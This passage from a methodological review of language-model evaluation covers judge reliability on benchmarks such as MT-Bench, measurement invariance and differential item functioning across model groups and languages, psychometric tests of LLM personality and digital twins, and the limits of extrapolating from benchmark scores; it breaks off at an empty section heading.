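Anand studied the same problem in real benchmarks that use language models as judges. Forty-two systems answered questions from MT-Bench, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, and 36 of them also answered a fourth set of questions that Anand built. Nine judges scored every answer three times on a scale from 0 to 5.

With one judge and unlimited items, the only relative error left is the system × judge interaction. The coefficient therefore approaches a limit, which Anand calls the ceiling:

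single-judge ceiling = system variance / (system variance + system × judge variance)

The table gives this ceiling for all nine judges and for the six current judges that Anand used as the primary universe. The last two columns show how many judges a benchmark with 30 items and three runs needs to reach 0.8.

| Questions | Ceiling, nine judges | Ceiling, six judges | Judges needed, nine-judge universe | Judges needed, six-judge universe |
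|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anand's own set | 0.746 | 0.929 | 2 | 1 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.792 | 0.918 | 2 | 1 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.706 | 0.829 | 7 | 3 |
| MT-Bench | 0.600 | 0.798 | 25 | 5 |

The wider universe includes the deliberately weak judge and the older one, which disagree more with the others about which systems are good. MT-Bench needs 25 judges if the claim covers judges like these and five if it doesn't. Anand concludes that a single current judge can't reach 0.8 on MT-Bench with any number of questions. The estimated ceiling is 0.798, but its 95 percent interval runs from 0.68 to 0.87, so the true ceiling could be above or below 0.8.

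The ceiling also depends on the object of measurement. MT-Bench's ceiling with nine judges fell from 0.600 to 0.404 when Anand treated the model alone as the object, instead of each combination of model and prompt configuration. The ceiling fell because much of the variance between systems came from their prompts.

With 30 questions and one judge from the nine-judge universe, the smallest detectable difference on MT-Bench was 0.63 points. Using all 80 questions reduced it only to 0.54. All 17 published MT-Bench improvements that Anand could compare with this figure were smaller, with a median of 0.17 points.

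Anand built the fourth set by trying 71 questions on five systems and keeping the 38 on which their scores differed most. This raised the variance between systems to about ten times that of MT-Bench, which is why the ceiling is so high. But systems also differed more in which questions they did well on, and the detectable difference in raw points was 1.24, about twice MT-Bench's. Relative to the spread between systems, it was smaller than MT-Bench's (1.77 standard deviations compared with 2.67). Selecting questions this way also changes the universe. As Anand acknowledges, the set doesn't represent any particular range of tasks, so a high score on it is weak evidence of how well a system would handle a typical user's requests.

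### Changing how the judges score

Anand's judges first used a general rubric for answer quality, then scored MT-Bench with the benchmark's own instructions, which ask for a score from 1 to 10 and supply reference answers for mathematics, reasoning and coding. In a comparison limited to the same 38 systems, 33 questions and eight judges, the ceiling rose from 0.623 to 0.798, and the number of judges needed for a coefficient of 0.8 fell from 18 to 3. The new protocol costs nothing extra per call, but it changed the wording, the scale and the reference answers together, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of each.

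The detectable difference improved much less, from 0.61 to 0.56 points after conversion to the same scale. Anand's figures imply that the error variance fell by about a sixth, while the variance between systems roughly doubled. The new protocol therefore helped mainly by spreading the systems' scores further apart.

When the target is close to the ceiling, small changes in the estimates can greatly change the projected number of questions. With all the data Anand collected under the benchmark's own instructions, the ceiling was 0.804, and one judge would need 860 questions to reach 0.8. In the matched comparison, the ceiling was 0.798, so one judge could not reach 0.8 with any number of questions. A target of 0.75 is less sensitive to such changes. In the matched data, either two judges with 30 questions or one judge with 77 would reach it.

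In many benchmarks, judges choose the better of two answers instead of scoring each one. Anand compared 12 systems with GPT-4o mini on 24 questions, using four judges and showing the answers in both orders. Removing incomplete data left 11 systems in the combined analysis. The ceiling on the coefficient with a single judge was 0.986 (interval 0.934 to 1.000), so one judge was enough for a coefficient well above 0.8.

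However, these systems varied widely, with win rates from 10 to 87 percent. That spread allows a high coefficient even when the error is large. With one judge and 30 questions, the smallest detectable difference between two systems was 19.1 percentage points, and with 805 questions it was still 9.8. The pairwise test could separate strong systems from weak ones very reliably, but a buyer couldn't use it to choose between two systems five points apart.

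Pairwise comparison also adds answer order as a facet. Answers shown first had an average advantage of 8.6 points, but this advantage varied between systems, with a standard deviation of 7.3 points and a maximum of 25. Always showing the tested system first would therefore not cancel the effect when comparing systems. An evaluator should run both orders and average them.

### Spreading a fixed budget

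The tutorial *How many prompts, models, and runs?* uses simulated ratings of 120 requests written by learners of English to compare ways of spending a budget. The coefficient is 0.74 with one model, one prompt and one run. Five runs raise it to 0.78, and unlimited runs would raise it only to 0.80. Four calls give 0.84 when split across four prompts with one model, and 0.88 for the same money when split across two prompts and two models. Twelve calls, with four prompts and three models, give 0.93. Running each of those twelve combinations five times adds only 0.01.

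Messing's projections for the AILuminate safety labels show similar diminishing returns. With 141 answers, going from one judge and one prompt to three of each cuts the standard error by 49 percent at nine times the cost. The full design, with five prompts, three judges and eight runs, costs 120 times as much as the simplest one and cuts the error by only about another 5 percent.

Messing also tested whether such planning brings estimates closer to the truth. The data were 200 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, which need no judge because there is an answer key. Messing compared three ways of spending the same number of calls:

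- one prompt, with each question asked three times;
- one prompt, with each question asked once, which leaves money for more questions;
- a pilot with 30 questions, followed by a D study to decide what to add.

The design planned from the D study added the other 170 questions first and then more prompts. Asking each question three times produced 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as this planned design. The design with one prompt and one run stopped improving once all 200 questions were in use, and at larger budgets the planned design had about half its error. That advantage depends partly on the 200-question limit. MMLU has about 14,000 questions in total, so an evaluator using all of it could add questions for much longer before needing another prompt.

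An evaluator can also use several judges without having each one mark every answer. *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) assigns judges in rotation, so that the first judge marks the first answer, the second judge marks the second, and so on. Each judge marks the same number of answers, so their average differences in strictness cancel out. This takes the same number of judge calls as using a single judge.

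The researchers used five models as systems and as judges, and had each system answer the 80 MT-Bench questions ten times. They then drew thousands of smaller samples with five judge calls per question. The table shows how often the top-ranked system in a sample differed from the top-ranked system in the full data from all five judges. It also gives the standard error of Llama 3.3 70B's average score, calculated from the paper's variance components for these 80 questions.

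| Use of five judge calls per question | Standard error for Llama | Different system in first place |
|---|---|---|
| One judge marks five answers | 0.71 | 51.3% |
| A randomly chosen judge marks each of five answers | 0.07 | 32.8% |
| Five judges mark the same answer | 0.08 | 27.2% |
| Five judges each mark a different answer, in rotation | 0.06 | 20.0% |

Most of the 0.71 comes from the choice of judge. Part of that is because some judges are stricter with every system, but the judges also disagreed about which system was best. With 50 calls per question, a single judge still put a different system first about half the time, while rotation did so in 0.2 percent of samples. The choice mattered less on MindEval, a set of 50 simulated mental-health support conversations. There, a single judge picked a different winner in about 20 percent of samples, and the other three methods always agreed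 with the full panel.

Rotation works for prompts too. In the invented benchmark, the buyer needed 960 answers per system to detect a difference of half a point with ten prompts and 96 questions. If the buyer instead has 240 questions and uses each prompt for 24 of them, the error variance is 0.20 / 10 + 3.00 / 240 = 0.0325, which also meets the target with only 240 answers per system. All systems must get the same pairings of prompt and question, and the evaluator should shuffle the questions before assigning prompts, so that one prompt doesn't get all the mathematics questions. This design is for the final measurement, and the pilot should still cross prompts with questions.

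Rotation saves less when questions are scarce or expensive to write. Zhu and colleagues also assume that every judge costs the same, so an evaluator with one expensive judge and four cheap ones would need different proportions.

### What can go wrong in the pilot

A D study projects from the pilot's data, so a faulty pilot leads to a poor design. In the MMLU study, Messing excluded a fifth prompt that didn't tell the model to answer with a letter, and many of the answers hit the length limit before giving a letter. If Messing had kept that prompt and counted those answers as wrong, the prompts' share of the variance in average accuracy would have risen from 2.7 to 70 percent. Anyone following the D study would then have spent money on more prompts when they needed to fix one sentence instead.

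The response cache in Anand's study caused the opposite problem by copying scores, which hid the variation between runs. Anand detected the copies because the log recorded an identifier for every response. Anand also found that some reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before a score, returned nothing when the output limit left room only for the score. A judge can then be missing from the data even though the study's description still includes it.

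Even a well-run small pilot gives only a rough projection. Messing took 30 of the 150 items in a study of ideology ratings and projected the error variance of the full design. The projection was about a quarter too low for ratings from 1 to 5 and within 6 percent for pairwise choices. The pilot correctly identified the largest component in both cases, so an evaluator could rely on it to decide what to add first, but should leave some margin when calculating how much to add.

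### Errors that judges share

Dividing the system × judge component by the number of judges assumes that the judges' errors are independent. Judges from the same company may have similar preferences, so five of them may reduce error less than five independent judges would. In Anand's tests with five open-weight judges, disagreement was 2.17 times as large between model families as within them, after adjusting for differences in how the judges used the scale. Getting the same model from a second provider adds almost nothing, since switching providers in Anand's data produced at most 5 percent of the disagreement found between different current models.

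If all the judges share a bias, adding more of them doesn't reduce it. Suppose every judge gives an extra half point to long answers, and also has preferences of its own. Averaging over ten judges cuts the variance from individual preferences to a tenth, but leaves the half point unchanged. If only one system writes long answers, its universe score over these judges is half a point too high. The variance component for systems includes this advantage as if it were a difference in quality, so the bias can raise the generalizability coefficient.

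The simulated data in *How many prompts, models, and runs?* include such a bias. The average scores from four prompts and three models had a high coefficient and correlated at 0.88 with those of human raters. But for each standard deviation of extra length (about ten words), the models gave 0.23 points more than the humans did. The tutorial found this only by comparing the gap between model and human scores with response length.

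Real judges can also gain reliability by repeating their errors. In the study by Zhu (not the Zhu who led *CyclicJudge*), Claude Haiku's marks had a KR-20 reliability of 0.52. If Haiku had made errors at the same rates but independently of one another, the reliability would have averaged 0.47. Its errors tended to occur together, on the same questions and in the same answers, which made the marks more consistent but not more accurate.

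Anand compared language models' ratings of news summaries with the consensus of three human experts. Going from one judge and 10 articles to nine judges and 50 articles raised the coefficient from 0.711 to 0.959. Kendall's tau between the models' ranking of the systems and the experts' ranking rose much less, from 0.596 to 0.710. The last few increases in judges and articles made the models' ranking more repeatable but brought it no closer to the experts' ranking. The experts have biases too, so perfect agreement with them isn't necessarily the goal.

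Answer length may explain some of the variance between systems in Anand's main study. It accounted for 13 to 17 percent of that variance on the public benchmarks, though some longer answers were presumably better. In Anand's own question set, which specified the format and length of answers, the correlation between length and score was almost exactly zero.

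## Checking whether items work the same way for different groups and languages

An evaluator can use enough items, prompts and judges to measure two groups of systems precisely and still measure something different in each group. The checks described so far change a condition and look for a change in the scores. A second tradition of invariance testing, which grew out of factor analysis and the study of test bias, allows groups to have different scores. Researchers in this tradition ask whether members of different groups who have the same underlying ability have the same chance of getting an item right.

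Suppose half of all weak models and 90 percent of all strong models solve a geometry problem, whichever company made them. Company A has 60 strong models and 20 weak ones, and company B has 20 strong and 60 weak. Then 64 of A's 80 models solve the problem (80 percent) and 48 of B's (60 percent). The scores differ by 20 points, but the item works the same way for both companies. Conversely, if one item is unusually hard for B's models and another is unusually easy for them, the two companies can have equal averages even though neither item works the same way for both.

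Meredith (1993), in *Measurement Invariance, Factor Analysis and Factorial Invariance*, gave the standard definition:

F(x | w, v) = F(x | w)

Here x is the observed scores, w is the trait or ability behind them, v is the group, and F is the probability distribution of the scores. If we know a respondent's trait level, also knowing their group should not change the distribution of scores we expect. Researchers can't observe the trait directly, so they need a model that connects it to the scores.

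### The factor model

The usual model for one item is:

score = intercept + loading × trait + error

The *intercept* is the expected score when the trait is at zero. Researchers often set zero at the average of one group. The *loading* is how many points the expected score rises when the trait rises by one unit. The error includes everything else that affects the answer.

A questionnaire item about sociability might have answers from 1 to 5, an intercept of 3 and a loading of 0.8. Someone one unit above average then has an expected score of 3.8. If the loading in a second country is only 0.4, an equally sociable person there has an expected score of 3.4, because each unit of sociability raises the expected score by half as much. If the loading is 0.8 but the intercept is 2.5, people in the second country have expected scores half a point lower than equally sociable people in the first, perhaps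 because the translation sounds more extreme.

Researchers test for such differences in steps, and each step keeps the earlier requirements and adds another.

| Step | What must be the same in each group | What researchers can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items belong to which trait | Whether the same traits organize the answers |
| Metric | The loadings | How the trait relates to other variables |
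| Scalar | The intercepts | Average levels of the trait |
| Strict | The error variances | How precisely the items measure the trait |

Meredith called the scalar step "strong" invariance. Vandenberg and Lance did much to standardize the sequence in *A Review and Synthesis of the Measurement Invariance Literature* (2000). They advised researchers to stop if the configural step fails, because the groups then have no common trait to compare.

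How many steps a scale needs to pass depends on how it will be used. *Measurement invariance of the PROMIS emotional distress and subjective well-being domains* compared autistic teenagers with teenagers in the general population. The depression scale passed the scalar step, so researchers can compare the two groups' averages. The anger scale passed only the metric step, which may be enough for a study that uses it as an outcome among autistic teenagers alone.

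Meredith argued that fair selection requires the strict step. Suppose a test has a pass mark of 75, and two applicants would both average 70 over many attempts. If errors have a standard deviation of 5 points in the first applicant's group and 10 in the second's, the first applicant has a 16 percent chance of passing and the second has a 31 percent chance. Wu, Li and Zumbo also treat strict invariance as necessary for comparing constructs across countries, though many researchers stop at the scalar step when they only want to compare average trait levels.

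### Judging the fit

To test a step, researchers fit the model twice, first with the relevant parameters free to differ between groups and then with them held equal. They check how much worse the second model fits. The *chi-square* statistic measures the discrepancy between the model and the data. The *comparative fit index* (CFI) runs from 0, for a model in which the items are unrelated, to 1. The *root mean square error of approximation* (RMSEA) measures misfit relative to the model's degrees of freedom, so lower is better.

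Many researchers follow Hu and Bentler's 1999 guideline that a model should have a CFI of about 0.95 or more and an RMSEA of about 0.06 or less. They then accept the next step in invariance testing if the CFI falls by less than 0.010 and the RMSEA rises by less than 0.015.

These criteria can conflict. *Psychometric validation and measurement invariance of the Health-Promoting Lifestyle Profile II* compared male and female students in Honduras. Holding the loadings equal raised chi-square by 930 for 46 degrees of freedom, when chance would add about 46, so by that test some loadings clearly differ. But the CFI fell by only 0.001, and the researchers concluded that metric invariance held.

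The chi-square test becomes more sensitive as the sample grows, so in a large study it can reject invariance because of differences too small to matter. The CFI summarizes the fit of the whole model, so it may hardly change when one item among fifty works very differently between groups. Its cut-offs also come from simulations of particular models and sample sizes. Neither statistic measures how far the group averages would move if the model allowed items to differ between groups. A researcher who wants to compare averages should calculate them with and without allowing those differences and report the change.

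### When some items differ

Byrne, Shavelson and Muthén argued in *Testing for the Equivalence of Factor Covariance and Mean Structures* (1989) that a few faulty items need not prevent a comparison. Under *partial invariance*, researchers let the loadings or intercepts of those items differ between groups and hold those of the other items equal. These other items, called *anchors*, link the groups' scales. In simulations, Bandalos found in *Partial invariance in loadings and intercepts* (2008) that unequal loadings did not harm the later steps when those loadings were correctly identified in the model.

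*Help-seeking for mental health* compares Italian and South Korean students' answers to six items on self-stigma. Requiring equal loadings lowered the CFI by only 0.006, but also requiring equal intercepts lowered it by another 0.047. When the researchers freed three of the six intercepts, the model did not fit significantly worse than the metric model, and they concluded that cautious comparisons of the averages were defensible. The article prints a CFI of 0.913 for both the full and partial scalar models, but its chi-square figures imply about 0.947 for the partial one. That value is 0.013 below the metric model's, so the partial model narrowly misses the usual cut-off for a drop in CFI, although it passes the chi-square test.

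To find the items that differ, researchers often use a *modification index*, which estimates how much chi-square would fall if they dropped one equality constraint. *Measurement Invariance* (Cheung, 2025) also lists two alternatives, the alignment method and direct comparisons between items. In simulations by Yoon and Millsap (2007), searches with the modification index worked best when few items differed and the samples were large. When many items differ, the search can drop the constraints on items that work the same way and keep the differing items as anchors. The alignment method looks for a common scale on which most items differ very little and a few differ a lot.

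All of these methods assume that most items, or at least the chosen anchors, are unbiased. Suppose three items show a gap of 0.2 points between two countries and three others show a gap of 0.8. The estimated difference between the countries is then 0.2 if the first three items are the anchors and 0.8 if the other three are. The scores alone can't show which three items are biased, so someone has to study the wording, the translation and how people understood the questions.

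### A test for one item

Factor models suit ratings on a scale. For right-or-wrong answers, researchers often use *item response theory*, which gives each item a *difficulty* and a *discrimination* (how sharply it separates strong respondents from weak ones). Difficulty corresponds roughly to the intercept in a factor model, and discrimination to the loading. Reise, Widaman and Pugh (1993), in *Confirmatory Factor Analysis and Item Response Theory*, applied both approaches to mood ratings from Minnesota and China.

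An item that is harder for one group than for another of equal ability has *differential item functioning* (DIF). The *Mantel-Haenszel test* can detect it without fitting either kind of model. The analyst sorts respondents into bands by total score and compares the groups' answers to the item within each band. Mantel and Haenszel devised the method in 1959 for studies of disease, and researchers at the Educational Testing Service (ETS) later adapted it to test items.

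Suppose two groups of 80 AI models take the same benchmark, and these are their results on one question:

| Total score | Group A right | Group A wrong | Group B right | Group B wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20 | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| High | 36 | 4 | 30 | 10 |

Among low scorers, the odds of a right answer are 20 to 20 in group A and 10 to 30 in group B, so A's odds are three times B's. Among high scorers they are 36 to 4 and 30 to 10, which is again a ratio of three. To combine the bands, the analyst multiplies A's right answers by B's wrong ones in each band, divides by the 80 models in that band, and adds the results. The analyst then does the same with A's wrong answers and B's right ones, and divides the first total by the second:

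common odds ratio = (20 × 30 / 80 + 36 × 10 / 80) / (20 × 10 / 80 + 4 × 30 / 80) = 12 / 4 = 3.0

ETS converts this ratio to its *delta* scale by multiplying the ratio's natural logarithm by −2.35, which gives −2.35 × 1.099 = −2.58. A negative value means that the item is harder for group B. ETS classes DIF as large if delta is at least 1.5 in size and significantly greater than 1. The standard error here is about 0.91, so the one-sided 95 percent lower limit on the size is 2.58 − 1.645 × 0.91, or 1.09. This is just above 1, so the item narrowly qualifies as having large DIF.

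Group A answered this question correctly 70 percent of the time and group B 50 percent. Half of each group is in each band, so a difference in overall scores doesn't explain the gap. In the geometry example, the same 20-point gap would give a common odds ratio of 1 and a delta of 0.

### Interpreting a flagged item

The test shows that models with similar totals perform differently on this question, but it doesn't show why. The question may have been in the training data of group A's models, or the notation may suit them. Meredith traced much apparent item bias to second abilities on which the groups differ. If a physics question also requires converting units, and group B is weak at that, the question will show DIF. An evaluator who considers unit conversion part of physics should keep the question. If the second ability is reading a long and irrelevant story, the evaluator should rewrite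 the question.

Total scores are also an imperfect substitute for ability. Meredith and Millsap proved in *On the Misuse of Manifest Variables in the Detection of Measurement Bias* (1992) that equal results among people with the same observed score are not, in general, equivalent to equal results among people with the same ability. If group A is stronger overall, more of its low scorers will be models that had bad luck, so its low scorers will tend to be more able than B's. A sound item can then appear to favor A. Longer tests and narrower score bands reduce the problem. The two bands in the example are too wide for real use.

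The test also misses problems that affect every item. Suppose a parser marks a tenth of group B's correct answers as wrong throughout the benchmark. B's total scores fall along with its results on each question, so hardly any item stands out.

Even large DIF in one item may have little effect on the total score. The flagged question lowers group B's success rate by 20 percentage points, but in a 100-question benchmark that lowers B's average by only 0.2 percentage points. Dozens of flagged items could matter a great deal if most of them disadvantaged the same group.

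### Personality tests for language models

Many researchers have given language models personality questionnaires designed for people. In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) checked whether the items work the same way for models as for people. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, which are all old models now.

The first test used 50 items that include opposite statements, such as "I am extraverted" and "I am introverted". The researchers reversed the scores on items of the second kind, then subtracted the average for those items from the average for the others. The difference should be near 0 for someone who answers consistently and would be 4 for someone who strongly agrees with everything. It averaged close to 0 in a sample of about a million people, and was 0.6 for GPT-4 and 1.5 for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. GPT-4's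 difference was higher than that of 89 percent of the people, which is unusual but within the human range.

The second test used the Big Five Inventory-2, which has 60 items on five traits. Without further instructions, the models gave nearly the same answers every time. Factor analysis needs variation, so the researchers had each model answer as 100 invented people with short biographies. No model's answers grouped into the five traits the way people's answers do.

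Models with a single factor for each trait fitted both people's and GPT-4's answers poorly, with a CFI of 0.79 for people and between 0.74 and 0.78 for GPT-4, far below 0.95. When the researchers divided each trait into three narrower ones, as the inventory's designers intended, the CFI rose to 0.90 for people but fell to between 0.50 and 0.55 for GPT-4. No model of human personality fitted the language models' answers acceptably, so the researchers could not formally compare loadings and intercepts. GPT-4's coefficient alpha was nonetheless at least 0.90, slightly higher than people's 0.87. Its answers within each scale were consistent enough to look reliable, even though they lacked the structure that gives the scale its meaning for people.

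In a later paper, *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) looked closely at one item, "I am someone who is inventive, finds clever ways to do things". In a sample of 470 people, its loading on open-mindedness was 0.60, so the trait explained about 36 percent of the variance in the answers. In 100 runs of GPT-4, the loading was 0.25 and the trait explained about 6 percent.

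The numbers make this comparison look stronger than it is, because the human loading describes differences between people, while the GPT-4 loading describes differences between runs of a single model. Even a model with a stable personality could vary between runs for unrelated reasons. The analysis also had to leave out 18 of the 60 items because GPT-4 never changed its answer to them. The result does show that researchers can't apply the human scoring model to repeated runs of GPT-4. They would need a sample of many different models to find out whether differences *between* language models follow the human pattern.

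*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2026) requires at least scalar invariance before researchers compare the average scores of people and language models. For answers on a short scale, such as 1 to 5, the equivalent is *threshold invariance*, meaning that respondents in both groups switch from one option to the next at the same trait levels. By this standard, a difference in questionnaire scores alone does not give a clear meaning to the claim that a chatbot is "more agreeable than the average person". Invariance also would not establish whether the answers predict how the chatbot behaves.

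### Digital twins

A *digital twin* in survey research is a language model that receives information about a real person and tries to answer as that person would. In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, Zhang and Ma (2026) used two personality inventories to compare twins with the people they imitated. They used four recent models, including Gemma 4 31B and DeepSeek V4-Flash, and varied how much information each model received about the person.

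The researchers used networks instead of a factor model. In these networks, items form a cluster if people tend to answer them alike, and there are counterparts to the configural and metric steps. On the first inventory, Gemma's twins always reproduced the five expected clusters, while the other models' twins sometimes did so only after the researchers removed some items. But no set of twins passed the metric step. More than half of the items had significantly different loadings for twins and people, and the twins' loadings were often stronger. An item that is only loosely related to a trait in people may therefore be closely related to it in twins, as if the model's answers were based on a textbook description of the trait.

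The second inventory gave better results, with every comparison reaching partial metric invariance and fewer than half of the items differing. People's own answers to this inventory did not form five clean clusters, so the mismatch in structure was partly due to the inventory.

Giving the twins more relevant information improved their predictions of people's answers but did not make the measurement fully equivalent. Zhang and Ma also used some of the real answers to correct the average for each item. This removed most of the difference in average trait scores but hardly changed how well the twins' answers to each item tracked differences between people. A company could therefore calibrate its twins to match its customers' averages and still be unable to tell which customers would agree with a given statement. The network tests did not cover intercepts, so passing all of them would still not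 have justified comparing uncorrected averages.

### The same questions in other languages

Translation can change an item's difficulty even when the correct answer stays the same. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, gave about 100 language models two translated benchmarks. MGSM has 250 school mathematics problems in 11 languages, and their version of Global MMLU has 400 multiple-choice questions in seven languages, on subjects from business to medicine. The groups compared are the language versions of each test, and the same models take every version.

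For each language, the researchers estimated every item's difficulty, its discrimination, and the chance that a very weak model guesses it correctly. They measured agreement between languages with *Kendall's W*, which is 1 if the items rank in the same order in every language.

| Parameter | W on MGSM | W on Global MMLU, by subject area |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | 0.52 | 0.52 to 0.66 |
| Guessing | 0.41 | 0.37 to 0.55 |
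| Discrimination | 0.18 | 0.17 to 0.28 |

If the rankings were unrelated, W would average about 0.09 with 11 languages and 0.14 with seven. So a question that is hard in English tends to be hard in other languages, but one that separates strong models from weak ones in English may not do so in Swahili.

Dhar and colleagues then tested each item for differential item functioning (DIF) relative to English. They used the quarter of items with the most stable difficulty ranks as anchors, to remove overall differences between the languages. On average, 48.3 percent of the tested MGSM items and 31.8 percent of the Global MMLU items had significant DIF. Swahili had the highest rate on Global MMLU, at 69 percent. For a model whose ability matched a flagged item's difficulty, the shift was equivalent to a change of roughly 38 percentage points in the chance of a correct answer.

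The researchers concluded that the instability comes from particular items rather than whole languages, and that better translations could in principle reduce it. The first conclusion follows partly from the method, because the anchors remove any difficulty that a language adds to every item. Every question could be harder in Swahili, and some could also change more than others. The conclusion about translation is plausible, but the researchers did not retranslate the flagged items and test them again. Some shifts may occur because the models saw little text in a language during training, which a better translation can't fix.

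Rankings were more stable than individual items. When the researchers chose half of the MGSM questions by their difficulty in one language and used them to rank models in another, the median correlation with the ranking on the full test was 0.95, compared with 0.88 on Global MMLU. Choosing MGSM questions at random within a language gave a similar correlation, 0.96, which suggests that the models differed so much that almost any half of the questions would put them in a similar order. An evaluator can therefore tolerate a lot of DIF when only separating very different models, but not when measuring how much worse a model is in Telugu than in English. All the models had fewer than 20 billion parameters, and the largest current models may have less trouble with translations.

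### Models are not independent respondents

A sample of 500 language models may come from only a few separate pretraining runs, whereas 500 people have had nearly 500 separate upbringings. Sühr and colleagues point out that an online leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face lists about 4,500 models, but many are modified versions of a few pretrained ones. Even models built from different pretrained ones were trained on overlapping collections of web text, and some were trained on one another's outputs, so they are likely to share gaps and mistakes.

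The usual tests treat respondents as independent. Suppose that each group of 80 in the Mantel-Haenszel example contains ten families of eight related models, and that relatives' results on the question correlate at 0.3 even when their total scores are similar. The variance of the estimate is larger by a factor of about 1 + (8 − 1) × 0.3, or 3.1, so the 80 models provide as much information as about 26 independent ones. The standard error of delta rises from 0.91 to about 1.6. The 95 percent interval runs from −5.7 to +0.6, so an item that seemed to have large DIF might have none.

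This affects the language study too, because Dhar and colleagues took their models from the same leaderboard. Their test treats the models' answers as independent, which probably makes some shifts look more certain than they are. Using the same models in both languages has the opposite effect, because it cancels some of the chance variation from which models were chosen. The net effect on the number of flagged items is unclear. They also checked their estimates by splitting the models into two halves, but if related models ended up in both halves, the agreement between the halves would be too high.

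Relatedness among models can distort the factors as well as their standard errors. If a third of the sample descends from one model that had extra training in law, scores on legal questions will correlate. A researcher could mistake the effect of that training for a general "legal reasoning" ability. Adding more descendants of the same model would make the factor look better established.

Lin recommends deciding what counts as an independent unit before collecting data, then using methods that allow for clusters of related observations. To compare models, an evaluator could keep one model from each family or resample whole families instead of single models. Both methods reflect how little information there is, and both are limited because few companies pretrain models from scratch. Running one model 1,000 times, or giving it 1,000 personas, doesn't add any families.

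### Whether comparisons need invariance

Robitzsch and Lüdtke argue in *Why Full, Partial, or Approximate Measurement Invariance Are Not a Prerequisite for Meaningful and Valid Group Comparisons* (2023) that researchers don't need scalar invariance to compare group averages, although textbooks often present it as a requirement. They argue that an item with DIF may still test part of the subject. If students in one country are especially weak at fractions, removing the fraction questions hides part of the difference in mathematics. Partial invariance has a similar effect, because the anchor items then determine the comparison. Researchers can instead average over all the items and count the variation between them as uncertainty.

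In the earlier example, three items showed a gap of 0.2 points and three a gap of 0.8, so the average gap is 0.5. If the six items are a random sample from a larger universe, the 95 percent interval for the average gap across that universe is about 0.16 to 0.84, not counting the uncertainty from sampling respondents. This is the approach of generalizability theory, which would treat the variation in the gap from item to item as an interaction between group and item.

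The best objection to averaging is that it treats faults in the questions as part of the subject. If three questions are badly translated, their average includes the translators' mistakes, and a wider interval doesn't remove a bias they share. Robitzsch and Lüdtke can answer that researchers should remove such questions after examining their content, not because a statistical test flagged them. That seems right for claims about success on a defined universe of questions. The claim that one model answers more of a hospital's questions correctly than another doesn't assume that a single ability explains the answers. But the claim that a chatbot is more extraverted than people assumes a common trait, and an average over items can't provide evidence for that trait.

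Welzel, Brunkert, Kruse and Inglehart raise a different objection in *Non-invariance? An Overstated Problem With Misconceived Causes* (2021). In international surveys of values, some countries' answers cluster near one end of the scale. The items then have little room to vary, so their correlations and loadings shrink even if everyone understands the questions the same way. Welzel and colleagues also found that measures that failed invariance tests were still related to other features of countries as theory predicted. The limit on correlations applies to benchmarks too. A question that 98 percent of models solve can correlate at most 0.14 with one that half of them solve, however similar the two questions are.

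Meuleman and colleagues replied in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research* (2022) that factor models for ordered categories can allow for answers near the end of a scale. They also objected that a biased score can still correlate with outside variables. For example, leaked benchmark questions might raise the scores of the largest companies' models most. If those models are also better at real work, the inflated scores will predict real performance quite well while still exaggerating the gap between large and small companies' models.

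Funder and Gardiner's main concern in *Misgivings About Measurement Invariance* (2024) is that if journals required invariance, they would discourage comparisons between cultures that could have been informative. Few measures pass the strict tests in many countries, and a failed test is often little guide to the practical consequences. Funder and Gardiner put more weight on whether scores relate to other things in the expected way.

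Lasker's *Measurement Invariance Testing Works* (2024) gives the strongest experimental case for keeping invariance tests. In two experiments, some participants watched a video explaining the rules behind a common type of pattern puzzle, while others watched an unrelated video. The first group then did better on the puzzles than their results on other intelligence tests would predict. Invariance tests detected this difference, whereas comparing puzzle scores alone would have made the trained group look more intelligent. The same problem arises when a developer trains a model on thousands of puzzles in a benchmark's format. An evaluator can look for it by checking whether the model does better on those items than its other results would predict.

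## Checking whether results hold on other tasks and in actual use

Training a model on thousands of puzzles in one format may raise its score on every new puzzle in that format without making it better at other problems. *Generalization* means drawing conclusions from the observed cases about more cases of the same kind, and here those conclusions would be correct. *Extrapolation* means drawing conclusions about cases of another kind, such as different tasks, different software or actual use. A larger sample makes generalization more reliable but doesn't help with extrapolation.

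### Two inferences that need different evidence

Suppose the hospital group draws 200 questions at random from its telephone log, and its pharmacists mark 91 percent of the assistant's answers as correct. The group is generalizing if it applies that figure to the rest of the log, but extrapolating if it applies it to questions about children or concludes that patients take their medicines correctly after reading the answers. The difference depends on what the group sampled, so if the test included questions about children, applying the result to other such questions would be generalization.

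Kane (2013) treats validation as an argument. Anyone who proposes a use for a score sets out each inference that leads from the score to that use, states the assumptions behind it, and looks for evidence for and against them. In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026) apply this approach to machine learning. They argue that generalization is safe if the test data are independent of the model, are drawn independently from one source, and are numerous enough. Extrapolation needs evidence that scores stay similar on other relevant tasks and data, and that results on one measure of success are informative about results on others.

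They also describe a third inference, from a set of benchmarks to an abstract task such as "image classification". This inference depends on judgment as well as data. ImageNet, a collection of labeled photographs that dominated computer vision research, gives each image a single label, although about 20 percent of the images have several plausible ones. A model is marked correct if the official label is among its five guesses. For a photograph of a miniature schnauzer, the guesses "miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel, fan" are therefore marked correct, but five sensible descriptions of a dog in a street can be marked wrong if none matches the official label.

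Low scores also need careful interpretation. In the Fragile Families Challenge of 2017, researchers submitted 160 models to predict how teenagers' lives had turned out, using surveys of more than 4,200 families. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average, the best model scored 0.19 for school grades. To conclude that such outcomes are unpredictable, researchers would also have to rule out that the sample was too small or that the surveys missed something important.

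### Why supported steps may not join up

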